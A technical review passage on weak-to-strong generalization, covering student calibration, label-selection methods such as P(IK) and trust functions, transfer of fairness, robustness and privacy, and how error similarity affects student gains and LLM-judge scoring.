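Even the smallest supervisors were accurate and well calibrated. Pythia-70M reached 92.45% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.049, and GPT-2-Base reached 90.95% with an ECE of 0.042. Larger students tended to have a higher ECE. As supervisor size increased, the students became more accurate, but the students' ECE first fell and then rose. Yao and colleagues suggest a trade-off between the supervisor's own calibration and its disagreement with the student.

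The students normally trained for a single pass through the data. When the smallest models were the supervisors and the students trained for longer, the larger students' accuracy and ECE both fell towards the supervisor's values. The accuracy of GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, fell below its supervisor's 90.95%. A developer who chose the stopping point by lowest ECE would therefore have picked the less accurate students. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh et al., 2025) finds that overtraining can also hurt performance in a mathematical model with plentiful data.

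These longer runs all used well-calibrated supervisors. Imitating a badly calibrated supervisor should make the student's calibration worse, but the runs did not test this.

### What a reward for confidence does

The auxiliary confidence loss trains the student on a mix of the weak label and the student's own answer, treated as certain. If the student fits these targets exactly and gives the answer to which it assigns the higher probability, its confidence is (1 − α)·*w* + α, where *w* is the supervisor's probability for that answer and α is the weight on the student's own answer.

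With α at 0.75, as for OpenAI's largest students, a student trained on labels with 20% random flips would have a confidence of 0.95 instead of 0.8. This is an improvement, because the student is always right here. But if the supervisor gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.7 and the student learns that answer, the student's confidence in the mistake rises to 0.925. The student's confidence is at least 0.75 even when the supervisor gives its answer a probability of 0, so the student must be overconfident on average if its accuracy is below 75%. Real students don't fit their targets exactly, so the effect should be weaker in practice.

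This is a calculation, and the published comparisons mostly concern accuracy. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) compares the loss with ordinary training, using GPT-2 as the supervisor and Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, as the student. It reports accuracy and performance gap recovered (PGR) but not calibration. The loss raised accuracy on science questions from 77.9% to 82.2%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, it lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 62.2%, below the supervisor's 64.9%. The student trained with the loss was therefore wrong on more than a third of the BoolQ questions, and the loss may also have made it more confident.

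A loss can encourage confidence without distorting it if it takes account of whether the answer is right. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, use the loss

(*c* − *r*)² − *r*

where *c* is the stated confidence and *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected loss is lowest when *c* equals *p*, so exaggeration doesn't pay. Using this loss to train a student would require clean labels, since *r* depends on the correct answer.

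### Correcting confidence after training

The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Developers choose the constant that makes the probabilities best fit a set of clean labels. On yes-or-no questions, this does not change which answers the model is most confident in. It could raise the confidence of the student trained on randomly flipped labels from 0.8 to nearly 1, and lower that of the student with systematic errors from nearly 1 to 0.8. The second student's ECE would then be close to zero, but its confidence still would not show which fifth of its answers were wrong.

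Kong and colleagues correct a strong model's confidence without clean labels by comparing it with a weaker model that is better calibrated. In their example, both models estimate the probability that an investment will double in value. The strong model's estimate is 10% for half of the cases and 70% for the other half, an average of 40%. The weaker model is known to be calibrated and its estimate is always 50%, so half of the investments must double and the strong model's average is too low.

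The method makes the smallest change that removes the contradiction. Here it moves the strong model's forecasts to 20% and 80%. This lowers its Brier score by 0.01 for any true rates in the two halves that average 50%. In tests on three families of language models with about 8 billion parameters, the method reduced the strong model's ECE by over 40% on common benchmarks. The strong models had been trained to follow instructions, and the weaker references were the same models before that training, when models are often better calibrated.

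Li and Cai proved that unlabelled data alone cannot show whether a student has improved on its supervisor. Kong and colleagues avoid that kind of obstacle by assuming that the weaker model, which they use as a reference, is calibrated. They also prove a guarantee for a reference that is only approximately calibrated, but the guaranteed gain shrinks as the reference's calibration error grows. A small supervisor finetuned on clean labels might be calibrated well enough, but a rule that is always certain and wrong on 20% of questions would not be, and using it as the reference could pull the student's confidence towards the rule's mistakes.

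Confidence can also be useful without being treated as a probability. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence, checks a random sample from each group, and combines the results to estimate overall accuracy. For the student with systematic errors, every answer would fall into the most confident group. Checking a random 50 of them would almost certainly reveal mistakes, provided the checkers can recognise them, since the chance of drawing no wrong answers is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000.

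### Letting the student replace labels

Confidence can also help during training to identify which weak labels to replace or leave out. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan show that a student can still learn to answer the kinds of questions its supervisor is unsure about, even if training excludes them.

Lang, Huang and Li let the student use its own answer when it probably knows the right one. Their method works as follows:

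1. Put questions from another dataset, for which correct answers are available, to the strong model, and record which ones it gets right.
2. Train the model to predict from a question whether it will answer correctly. The researchers call this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know".
3. For each question in the new task, use the model's own answer as the label if P(IK) is above 0.8, and otherwise use the weak label.
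4. Adjust the remaining weak labels slightly towards the labels of similar questions.
5. Train the student on the resulting labels while it continues to learn P(IK).

The method needs clean labels for the other dataset but none for the new task. In the main experiments, the clean labels came from ARC, a set of science exam questions. Qwen-14B was again the student, and the table gives its accuracy when supervised by Qwen-1.8B. CosmosQA tests whether a model can infer what a short story leaves unstated.

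| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervisor | 83.8% | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| Ordinary training on weak labels | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | 89.5% | 82.5% | 81.3% |
| Ordinary training while also learning P(IK) | 90.0% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| Selective method | 90.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| Strong ceiling | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

The selective method was more accurate than every other weakly supervised method on all three tasks, whether the supervisor was Qwen-1.8B or the much weaker GPT-2. It beat the best alternative by 0.06 to 2.4 percentage points. Its PGR on the three tasks was 71%, 41% and 45% with Qwen-1.8B, and 65%, 15% and 35% with GPT-2.

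Part of this improvement comes from the additional clean labels. A student that learned P(IK) from ARC but never used it to choose labels achieved about three quarters of the full method's gain over ordinary training on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA. Ordinary training had no ARC labels, so comparing it with the full method overstates the value of selecting labels.

#### Where P(IK) breaks down

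Predicting what the student knows was harder on tasks less like ARC. When P(IK) was trained and tested on the same dataset, its AUC was 0.92 on SciQ and 0.69 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When it was trained on ARC instead, its AUC was 0.89 on SciQ but only 0.48 on GSM8K, slightly worse than guessing. The method could therefore fail on the difficult, unfamiliar tasks where developers most need it.

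Another possible weakness is that P(IK) may partly reflect whether the proposed answer looks right. In SciQ, the student must judge whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. Lang, Huang and Li present six examples as evidence that harder items get lower scores. The three items with scores near 100% all have correct answers, such as "cancer" for the disease that results from an unregulated cell cycle. The three with scores near 13% have wrong or inexact answers, such as "acid snow". Six examples are too few to tell whether P(IK) has this weakness, but if it does, the student would mostly replace labels on items with correct answers and leave the others to the supervisor.

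When the supervisor's errors are systematic, the method helps most if the student doesn't share them and has a high P(IK), the estimated probability that it knows the answer. If both models learned the same misconception in pretraining and ARC doesn't test for it, P(IK) may be high for a wrong answer, and the student then trains on its own mistake. When P(IK) is low, the method keeps the supervisor's label.

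Adjusting each weak label towards the labels of similar questions offers little protection against the supervisor's errors. The original label keeps 90% of the weight, so the adjustment can turn a "no" into a "yes" only if the supervisor already gave "yes" a probability above 0.44. It can correct isolated errors within that range, but not a mistake the supervisor makes on all the similar questions, because their labels are wrong in the same way.

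### Scoring the supervisor's labels

*Trust Functions* looks for signs of error in the supervisor instead. It uses a small network to estimate the probability that a label is correct from the supervisor's internal state at the last word or symbol of the output. This estimate is the label's trust score, and the student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

The small network learns from a source dataset with clean labels, which let the researchers mark each of the supervisor's answers as right or wrong. It then scores labels for a different dataset in the same format. On general knowledge, for example, it learned from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and scored labels for five other multiple-choice datasets. In chess, it learned from one set of puzzles and scored labels for another from the same collection.

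The quality of the scores varied by subject. On general knowledge, the scores had an AUC of 0.92 and an ECE of 0.03, and 98% of the selected labels were correct. On the harder of two mathematics datasets, the ECE was 0.11 and 69% of the selected labels were correct. The scores became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

The table gives the accuracy of some of the students. All the students in a row trained on the same number of labels.

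| Student and task | Supervisor | Student before training | Random weak labels | Labels the supervisor was most confident in | Labels with highest trust scores | Clean labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo2-13B, general knowledge | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 75.1% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, general knowledge | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 85.7% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 25.6% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
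| OLMo2-13B, chess | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 40.7% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, chess | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

On general knowledge, students trained on the trusted labels were statistically indistinguishable from those trained on clean labels in five of eight cases, better in one and worse in two. Selecting labels by the supervisor's own confidence worked much less well, and sometimes no better than random selection. The OLMo2 results on chess show that the method does not always close the gap.

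*Trust Functions* measures progress from the student's accuracy before training, whereas PGR measures it from the supervisor's accuracy. In the first row, OLMo2-13B would have a PGR of 0.81 before any training, because it was already much more accurate than its supervisor. Training on random weak labels raises its PGR only to 0.83. By the paper's measure, the same training recovered 12% of the improvement that clean labels bring.

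#### Why filtered labels can beat clean ones

Qwen3-14B learned chess better from trusted weak labels than from clean ones. This could be because the filter favoured easier puzzles. The researchers tested this by randomly choosing weak labels with the same mix of difficulty. Accuracy rose for the smaller students but fell from 38.1% to 35.9% for Qwen3-14B, so difficulty alone does not explain the result.

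The official answers were not always the best moves. When the researchers replaced the selected puzzles' labels with the official answers, 4.7% of the labels changed and Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 44.1% to 43.6%. Most of the advantage therefore came from the choice of puzzles rather than their labels.

The team also used each trained student to supervise a larger one. Qwen3-14B, the last model in this chain, solved 48.2% of the puzzles. At each step in a chain, any mistake that the filter misses can pass to the next model.

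#### How many labels to keep

Choosing a cut-off for the trust score takes some clean labels from the new task. The researchers look at the labels above a possible cut-off and calculate

observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*))

where *n* is the number of those labels that they can check and δ is the accepted chance that the true error rate is higher than this limit. They choose the lowest cut-off for which the result is at most 10%. In their example this kept 16.1% of the labels, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong.

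With δ at 5%, the calculation requires at least 150 checked labels above the cut-off, even if none of them is wrong. If 5% are wrong, it requires about 600. The calculation covers each cut-off separately, so trying many raises the chance that one passes by luck.

#### Systematic errors that pass the filter

A trust function can recognise a systematic error if similar errors occur in the source dataset and the supervisor's internal state differs when it makes them. It may miss a kind of error that the source dataset doesn't cover. If the people who labelled the source dataset share the supervisor's bias, they mark the biased answers as correct, and the function learns to treat those answers as trustworthy.

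The 10% limit applies to all the selected labels together. If 5% of the labels are for one type of question and the supervisor gets all of those wrong, the error rate rises by only 5 percentage points and may well stay within the limit. The overall error rate would not reveal this pattern, but a random check of 150 labels would include about seven or eight of these questions, enough to show it to someone who compared error rates by question type.

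## Fairness, robustness and privacy: what passes from supervisor to student

Besides accurate answers and reliable confidence, developers may want a model to treat men and women alike, cope with unusual wording, and avoid revealing private text from its training data. *Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a student can improve on its supervisor in these respects, as it can in accuracy. The student often did so for fairness and for robustness, the ability to cope with altered inputs, but never for privacy. The published version (Sun, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern.

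### Four measures and their datasets

The main experiments used a 14-million-parameter Pythia model as the supervisor and a 410-million-parameter one as the student. Both are tiny by current standards. *Pythia* (2023) reports that the 410-million model answered only 21% of the harder ARC science questions correctly, when guessing would give about 25%. Results from such models are weak evidence about large ones.

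**Fairness.** The Adult dataset contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The demographic parity difference (DPD) compares how often the model predicts a high income for each sex:

DPD = P("high income" | man) − P("high income" | woman)

If the model predicts a high income for 28% of men and 10% of women, the DPD is 18 percentage points. By this measure, a model is fairest when its DPD is zero.

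**Restyled text.** The models learned to tell positive from negative sentences in SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset. The test sentences had the same meaning as their originals but a different style, for example with Shakespearean words. This made the test out-of-distribution, meaning that its inputs differed in kind from the training data. The training data excluded the originals of the test sentences.

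**Adversarial changes.** AdvGLUE++ contains texts altered by attack programs to make models fail, for example by adding typos or swapping words for near-synonyms. It covers six tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The score is the average accuracy over the six tasks and five attack programs.

**Privacy.** The team finetuned models on a sample of 10,000 Enron emails. The team then gave a model the beginning of a training email and let it write the next part. The extraction rate is the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that match the real email, so lower is better.

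A developer without clean labels could still compute the DPD, which requires only the model's predictions and each person's sex, and the extraction rate, which requires only the training text. The two robustness measures require correct answers.

### Three training arrangements

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared three ways of training the pair:

1. Neither model has a constraint, as in OpenAI's experiments.
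2. Only the supervisor has a constraint, such as a penalty for unequal predictions. The student trains on the constrained supervisor's labels in the ordinary way.
3. Both models have the constraint.

The constraint depends on the property. For fairness, each example adds this term to the loss:

λ·(*a* − *ā*)·*f*

Here *f* is the model's output, *a* is 1 for one sex and 0 for the other, and *ā* is the average of *a*. Averaged over the data, the term equals λ times the covariance between sex and prediction. Training therefore reduces any tendency to predict high incomes for the group with *a* = 1. The term keeps falling after the covariance becomes negative, so a very large λ would make the model favour the other sex.

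For adversarial changes, the model trains on both original and altered texts, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. For restyled text, training adds a little random noise to the numbers that represent each word.

The privacy constraint is differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect the model. At each training step, the procedure caps each example's influence and adds random noise. For any two datasets that differ in one example, and any set *S* of possible trained models, it guarantees

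P(model from dataset 1 is in *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(model from dataset 2 is in *S*) + δ

When ε and δ are small, the trained model reveals little about whether a particular email was in the data.

The team counted a property as generalizing from weak to strong if the student did better than its supervisor and the strong ceiling did better than the student. For adversarial changes, the team chose λ and the training length by test-set accuracy, which probably makes the scores slightly too high.

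### Results by property

The table shows whether the student improved on its supervisor. Where there are percentages, the supervisor's score comes first and the student's second.

| | No constraint | Supervisor constrained | Both constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness (DPD) | No | No | Yes |
| Accuracy on restyled text | Yes | Yes (72%, 75%) | Yes |
| Accuracy under adversarial changes | Yes | No | Yes |
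| Privacy (extraction rate) | No (18%, 45%) | No (14%, 44%) | No (14%, 26%) |

For fairness and adversarial changes, the constraints reduced accuracy on the ordinary task by at most 1.5%. The demographic parity difference (DPD) fell by up to 3 percentage points, which the paper describes as a 60% reduction, so it must have started at only about 5 points.

When both the supervisor and the student had constraints, the auxiliary confidence loss gave better fairness and robustness to adversarial changes than ordinary training, but only with a small weight on the student's own answers.

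### A more robust student that does not beat its supervisor

The "No" for adversarial changes is misleading. Constraining the supervisor raised its accuracy on altered texts from 71% to 78%. Its student was also more accurate on these texts than the unconstrained supervisor's student, but did not reach 78%. Because each student is compared with its own supervisor, the less robust student counts as a success and the more robust one as a failure. PGR has the same weakness.

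The adversarial result changed again when the team used a supervisor with 70 million parameters. Students with 410 million and 1 billion parameters no longer improved on this supervisor as expected, even when both supervisor and student had the constraint, though the results for fairness and restyled text generally held. With the 14-million-parameter supervisor, the pattern for all three properties also held for a student with 6.9 billion parameters. The adversarial gain seems to depend on a very weak supervisor, which limits its practical value because developers would normally use the best supervisor they have.

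Accuracy on altered text depends on both how well a model does the task and how much the changes hurt it. Suppose a supervisor scores 80% on ordinary sentences and 72% on restyled ones, and its student scores 85% and 75%. The student is more accurate on the restyled sentences, but it loses 10 points to the change of style, while the supervisor loses 8. Some of the apparent improvement in robustness may therefore come from the general gain in accuracy that weak-to-strong training often brings.

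The adversarial test has two further limits. The altered texts come from a fixed dataset, so nobody searched for changes that would fool this particular student. The constrained models had also trained on other texts from the same dataset, altered by the same five programs, so their scores do not show how well they would perform against a new kind of attack.

### Equal prediction rates with unequal errors

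Without constraints, the student's demographic parity difference was about the same as its supervisor's. Ordinary training should have this effect: if a supervisor predicts a high income for 15% of men and 10% of women, a student that matches the average label for each sex has the same difference of 5 percentage points. Constraining the supervisor reduces the difference in its labels, and therefore in the student's predictions. Ordinary training doesn't reduce it further, which may be why the student became fairer than its supervisor only when it was itself constrained.

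The DPD takes no account of whether the predictions are correct, so it can improve while the errors get worse. Suppose 300 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women have high incomes, and a constraint changes a classifier's predictions as follows:

| | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High earners correctly identified | 240 | 180 | 60 | 60 |
| Other people wrongly labelled high earners | 40 | 20 | 40 | 140 |
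| All predicted high earners | 280 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Total errors | 100 | 140 | 80 | 180 |

The demographic parity difference falls from 18 percentage points to zero, but the classifier makes more errors for both sexes, and more than twice as many for women. Worst-group accuracy, computed by sex, falls from 90% to 82%.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes the same problem in lending. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as the acceptance rates match. The paper notes that this can arise naturally when there is little training data for one group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect classifier if the groups' true outcome rates differ. In the example, correct predictions for everyone would give a DPD of 20 points.

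Hardt and colleagues propose two alternatives that use the true labels. Equal opportunity requires the classifier to identify the same share of true high earners in each group. Equalized odds also requires it to mislabel the same share of each group's other members.

Pawelczyk and colleagues repeated their fairness analysis using the share of actual high earners identified, and found the same pattern as with the DPD. They call this measure equalized odds, but it corresponds to equal opportunity because it leaves out people wrongly labelled as high earners. In the example, the constrained classifier satisfies equal opportunity because it identifies 60% of the high earners of each sex. It does not satisfy equalized odds, because it wrongly labels 16% of the women who are not high earners as high earners, compared with 3% of the men who are not. Even equalized odds only compares the groups,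 so a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone satisfies it.

### Why privacy is different

Privacy could hardly have met the team's standard for weak-to-strong generalization, because the strong ceiling was no more private than the supervisor. The team attributes this to larger models memorising more of their training data.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured this effect in the GPT-Neo family. They prompted the models with passages from their training data and counted a passage as memorised only if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. On a sample weighted towards repeated passages, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share memorised by 19 percentage points. GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40% of the passages, while a GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on different data, completed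 about 6%. Most of the difference therefore came from memorisation, though any model can guess some passages, such as number sequences, without having seen them.

The Enron results would be easier to interpret with a baseline like this. The extraction rate gives credit for partial matches, so some of the student's 45% could be stock phrases. The rate also depends on prompt length. Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of passages from their largest model with 50-token prompts and 65% with 450-token prompts.

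#### Whose emails leak

Pawelczyk and colleagues measured fairness and robustness on the same test data for every model. They measured privacy on each model's own training data, and the supervisor and student had trained on different emails. Constraining the supervisor limits what it memorises from its own emails but doesn't protect the student's emails, and the student's extraction rate fell only from 45% to 44%. Constraining the student directly reduced the rate to 26%.

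The experiment did not test whether the student leaks the *supervisor's* emails. The supervisor's privacy constraint should help prevent such leaks, because a differential-privacy guarantee also covers anything computed from the model's output without further use of the private data. The student therefore inherits the guarantee for those emails if it encounters them only through the supervisor's labels.

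However, the guarantee covers only finetuning, and both models had probably seen the emails before. Pythia models were pretrained on a text collection called the Pile (*Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, 2024). *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) lists the Enron emails among the collection's sources, with two passes through them for each pass through the whole collection. The extraction rates may therefore include text that the models memorised in pretraining. Measuring the rates before finetuning would show how much.

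#### Leakage through the labels

Without a privacy guarantee, a model's outputs can pass on some of what it has memorised. The evidence comes mostly from distillation, where a large model supplies the training signal for a smaller one. In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) trained the large model on one half of a set of instructions and the small models on the other half. The small models could still reproduce 11.35% of the examples that the large model had memorised. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) also finds that a large model's probabilities can carry information about memorised examples that were not in the smaller model's training data.

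Some of these examples may be easy for any model to complete. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, allowed for this by comparing the distilled model with one of the same size trained on the text in the ordinary way. The large model had memorised 1,955 passages that the ordinary small model had not, and the distilled model reproduced only 18 (0.9%). All three models had trained on the same passages, so the experiment does not isolate what passes through the large model's outputs.

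Borkar and colleagues also found that the student inherited 2.7 times as many of these passages when its labels were text written by the large model as when they were the large model's probabilities. In weak-to-strong training the supervisor is the smaller model, so it has probably memorised less for the student to inherit.

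## Models that make the same mistakes: similarity between supervisor, student and judge

Two models can make the same mistakes even if neither learned from the other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues measure how much the mistakes of two language models overlap. They find that students tend to gain more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own. They also find that a language model used as a judge to grade other models' answers gives higher scores to models that resemble it.

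### Adjusting agreement for chance

Accurate models agree often because they are usually right. Two models with 95% accuracy on four-option questions agree on about 90% of them even if their mistakes are unrelated. Two models with 80% accuracy agree on about 65%. Raw agreement makes the more accurate pair look more alike, although neither pair's mistakes overlap more than chance predicts.

*Beyond accuracy* proposed a correction called error consistency:

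similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative score means that they agree less often.

Goel and colleagues keep this formula but count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They also use the probabilities that the models give to every option, because a model that gives an option 51% hardly differs from one that gives it 49%. They compute their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), as follows:

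1. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement.
2. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the models' average probabilities for the correct option. Two unrelated models agree on the correct answer with probability *p*₁·*p*₂.
3. Assume that unrelated models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. With *n* options, they agree on a wrong answer with probability (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)/(*n* − 1).
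4. Add the results of steps 2 and 3 to get the expected agreement, and apply the formula above.

Suppose two models have 80% accuracy on 100 four-option questions and always put all their probability on one option. Their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 0.653. Their similarity depends on where the mistakes fall:

| Mistakes | Both right | One right | Both wrong, same answer | Both wrong, different answers | Agreement | CAPA | Error consistency |
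|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No overlap | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60% | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Some overlap | 70 | 20 | 6 | 4 | 76% | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Same questions, different answers | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Same questions, same answers | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On yes-or-no tasks with firm answers, the two measures are identical, and they are positive exactly when the student's copying rate is higher than its overall error rate. The earlier students A and B had the same accuracy and the same performance gap recovered (PGR), but their similarity to their supervisor is 0.47 for A and 0.74 for B.

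Two models can have a positive score without sharing a misconception. Suppose both models always get the easier half of the questions right, and each is right on 60% of the harder half, independently of the other. Both have 80% accuracy, and their CAPA is 0.15 only because the same questions are hard for both. Some wrong options also attract most models, but step 3 assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly across the wrong options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by checking how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question.

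CAPA also depends on the models' confidence. Two identical models that assign a probability of 0.8 to the correct answer on every yes-or-no question have a CAPA of 0, because their observed and expected agreement are both 0.68.

### Similarity and the student's gain

Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion. They trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 of OpenAI's yes-or-no language tasks, for 180 runs in total. The supervisor learned from about 5,000 clean labels and labelled about 5,000 other questions. The student trained on those weak labels with the auxiliary confidence loss.

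The team measured similarity before this last step, whereas Charikar and colleagues' misfit can be measured only after the student has trained on the weak labels. A developer could therefore use CAPA to choose a supervisor in advance, but would need some clean labels to compute the expected agreement.

On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy, below their supervisors' 79.2%, and reached 82.5% after training on weak labels. The strong ceiling was 86.3%. These averages give a PGR of about 0.46. The team measured gain from the student's starting accuracy, so the average gain was 7.4 percentage points.

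The gain was larger where supervisor and student were less similar, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy, since a student can gain more from a much more accurate supervisor. After the team controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity explained only about 12% of the remaining variation.

Even that weaker correlation is less certain than you would expect from 180 runs. Similarity varied much less between model pairs on the same task than it did between tasks, so the runs are closer to 15 independent observations, and a correlation of −0.35 could easily be due to chance. Tasks also differ in other ways that might affect the gain, such as how well pretraining covered them. Goel and colleagues say they have not established causation, which would require a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

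They also left out three weaker supervisors after some students became less accurate with them. Those supervisors were less accurate than the students had been at the start. A dissimilar supervisor doesn't help when it differs from the student mainly by being wrong more often.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why differences between supervisor and student help. In its example, the supervisor identifies a car's brand from the overall design, while the student uses the logo. The supervisor's errors depend on design features that are almost unrelated to the logo, so they act like random noise for the student and average out as the number of labels grows. This resembles the linear case, where a student drops the errors it cannot represent.

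In that account, the student gains by not copying the supervisor's mistakes. Goel and colleagues propose that the student also gains from complementary knowledge, meaning it learns things the supervisor knows and the student doesn't. The correlation fits both explanations.

### Complementary knowledge or elicitation

Burns and colleagues' explanation was elicitation: the weak labels bring out what the student already knows from pretraining. To separate the two, Goel and colleagues trained a ceiling model on the supervisor's clean labels. They assumed that this model shows everything that training can elicit. If the student is right where the ceiling model is wrong, its knowledge may have come from the supervisor. They sorted the questions by which of the two models was right and measured the student's accuracy in each group:

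| Who is right | Student's accuracy on test questions | Student's accuracy on its training questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supervisor and ceiling model | 97% | 98% |
| Ceiling model only | 72% | 56% |
| Supervisor only | 42% | 59% |
| Neither | 12% | 9% |

The student followed the supervisor and the ceiling model about equally on the questions it trained on, but followed the ceiling model much more on new ones. Goel and colleagues conclude that elicitation matters most, but that complementary knowledge also contributes significantly. They also argue that the usual ceiling is too low, because a student that was right whenever the supervisor or the ceiling model was right would reach 89.2%, compared with the ceiling model's 86.3%.

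The difference between those two figures means that the supervisor was right and the ceiling model wrong on only about 3% of test questions. The student got 42% of these right, which adds just over 1 percentage point to its accuracy. The ceiling model was right and the supervisor wrong on about 10% of the questions. The student got 72% of these right, which adds about 7 points.

Chance may also explain part of the 42%. The team found that training on a different random half of the clean labels changed about 10% of a model's predictions, and it attributes the 12% in the last row to such changes. But if accuracy stays the same on a yes-or-no task, half of the changed predictions go from wrong to right, which is about 5% of all questions and more than a third of the ceiling model's mistakes. A second ceiling model, trained on the other half of the clean labels, might therefore get many of the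 "supervisor only" questions right without learning anything from the supervisor. Its accuracy on them would be a better baseline than 12%.

### Judges that resemble the models they grade

Developers often use a language model as a judge when answers are too long or varied to mark automatically, and they usually avoid letting a model grade itself. Goel and colleagues tested whether using a different model as the judge solves the problem with self-grading. Nine judges graded 39 models, some of which also served as judges, on 8,707 difficult questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects.

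Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The multiple-choice answers were used to measure the models' accuracy and their similarity to each judge. The judges marked the answers in the models' own words as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges, so the team controlled for accuracy. After this control, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and all were statistically significant. When Qwen2.5-72B was the judge, models with a CAPA 0.1 higher scored about 5 percentage points higher at the same accuracy.

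This control is imperfect because it uses accuracy on the multiple-choice version. Qwen2.5-72B gave Qwen2.5-7B a score of 71% and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although Qwen2.5-7B had the lower multiple-choice accuracy (41% against 51%). But the team also found that Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did unusually well when answering in their own words, so part of the apparent favouritism towards them may reflect better answers.

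*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias by marking models' multiple-choice answers against a judge's own answers. A wrong answer counts as right if the judge made the same mistake, and a right answer counts as wrong if the judge got the question wrong. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

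The strongest challenge is to a narrower claim, that judges favour their own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) takes questions that the judge had answered badly and compares how often it preferred its own poor answer to a better one with a control, how often it preferred another model's poor answer. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62% of being the better ones, only 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Over all 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control.

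Most of the effect therefore seems to come from judges being unreliable on questions they cannot answer. The same could be true of Goel and colleagues' result, because a judge and a similar model fail on many of the same questions. The cause matters little for measuring a student's accuracy, since the judge approves the wrong answers either way.

Evidence on the remaining self-preference is mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer did not remove the effect. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong tendency for judges to favour their own model family.

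### When the judge shares the supervisor's blind spots

Suppose the judge makes the same mistakes as the supervisor that labelled the training data. In the earlier test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the supervisor is wrong on 300. The table shows the scores models would receive if the judge marked them against its own answers. The middle case assumes that the judge is wrong on half of the questions the supervisor got wrong, and that half of each model's copied mistakes are on those questions.

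| | True accuracy | Judge shares half of the supervisor's mistakes | Judge shares all of them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect imitator of the supervisor | 70% | 85% | 100% |
| Student B, 200 mistakes copied | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Student A, 150 mistakes copied | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Ceiling model, 80 mistakes in common | 90% | 83% | 76% |

If the judge shares all the supervisor's mistakes, the least accurate model gets the highest score and the most accurate gets the lowest, because a student loses a point for each of those mistakes it corrects. Even if the judge shares only half of the supervisor's mistakes, the imitator scores higher than the ceiling model. A developer who used these scores to pick a training method would end up with the one that makes the student copy the supervisor most.

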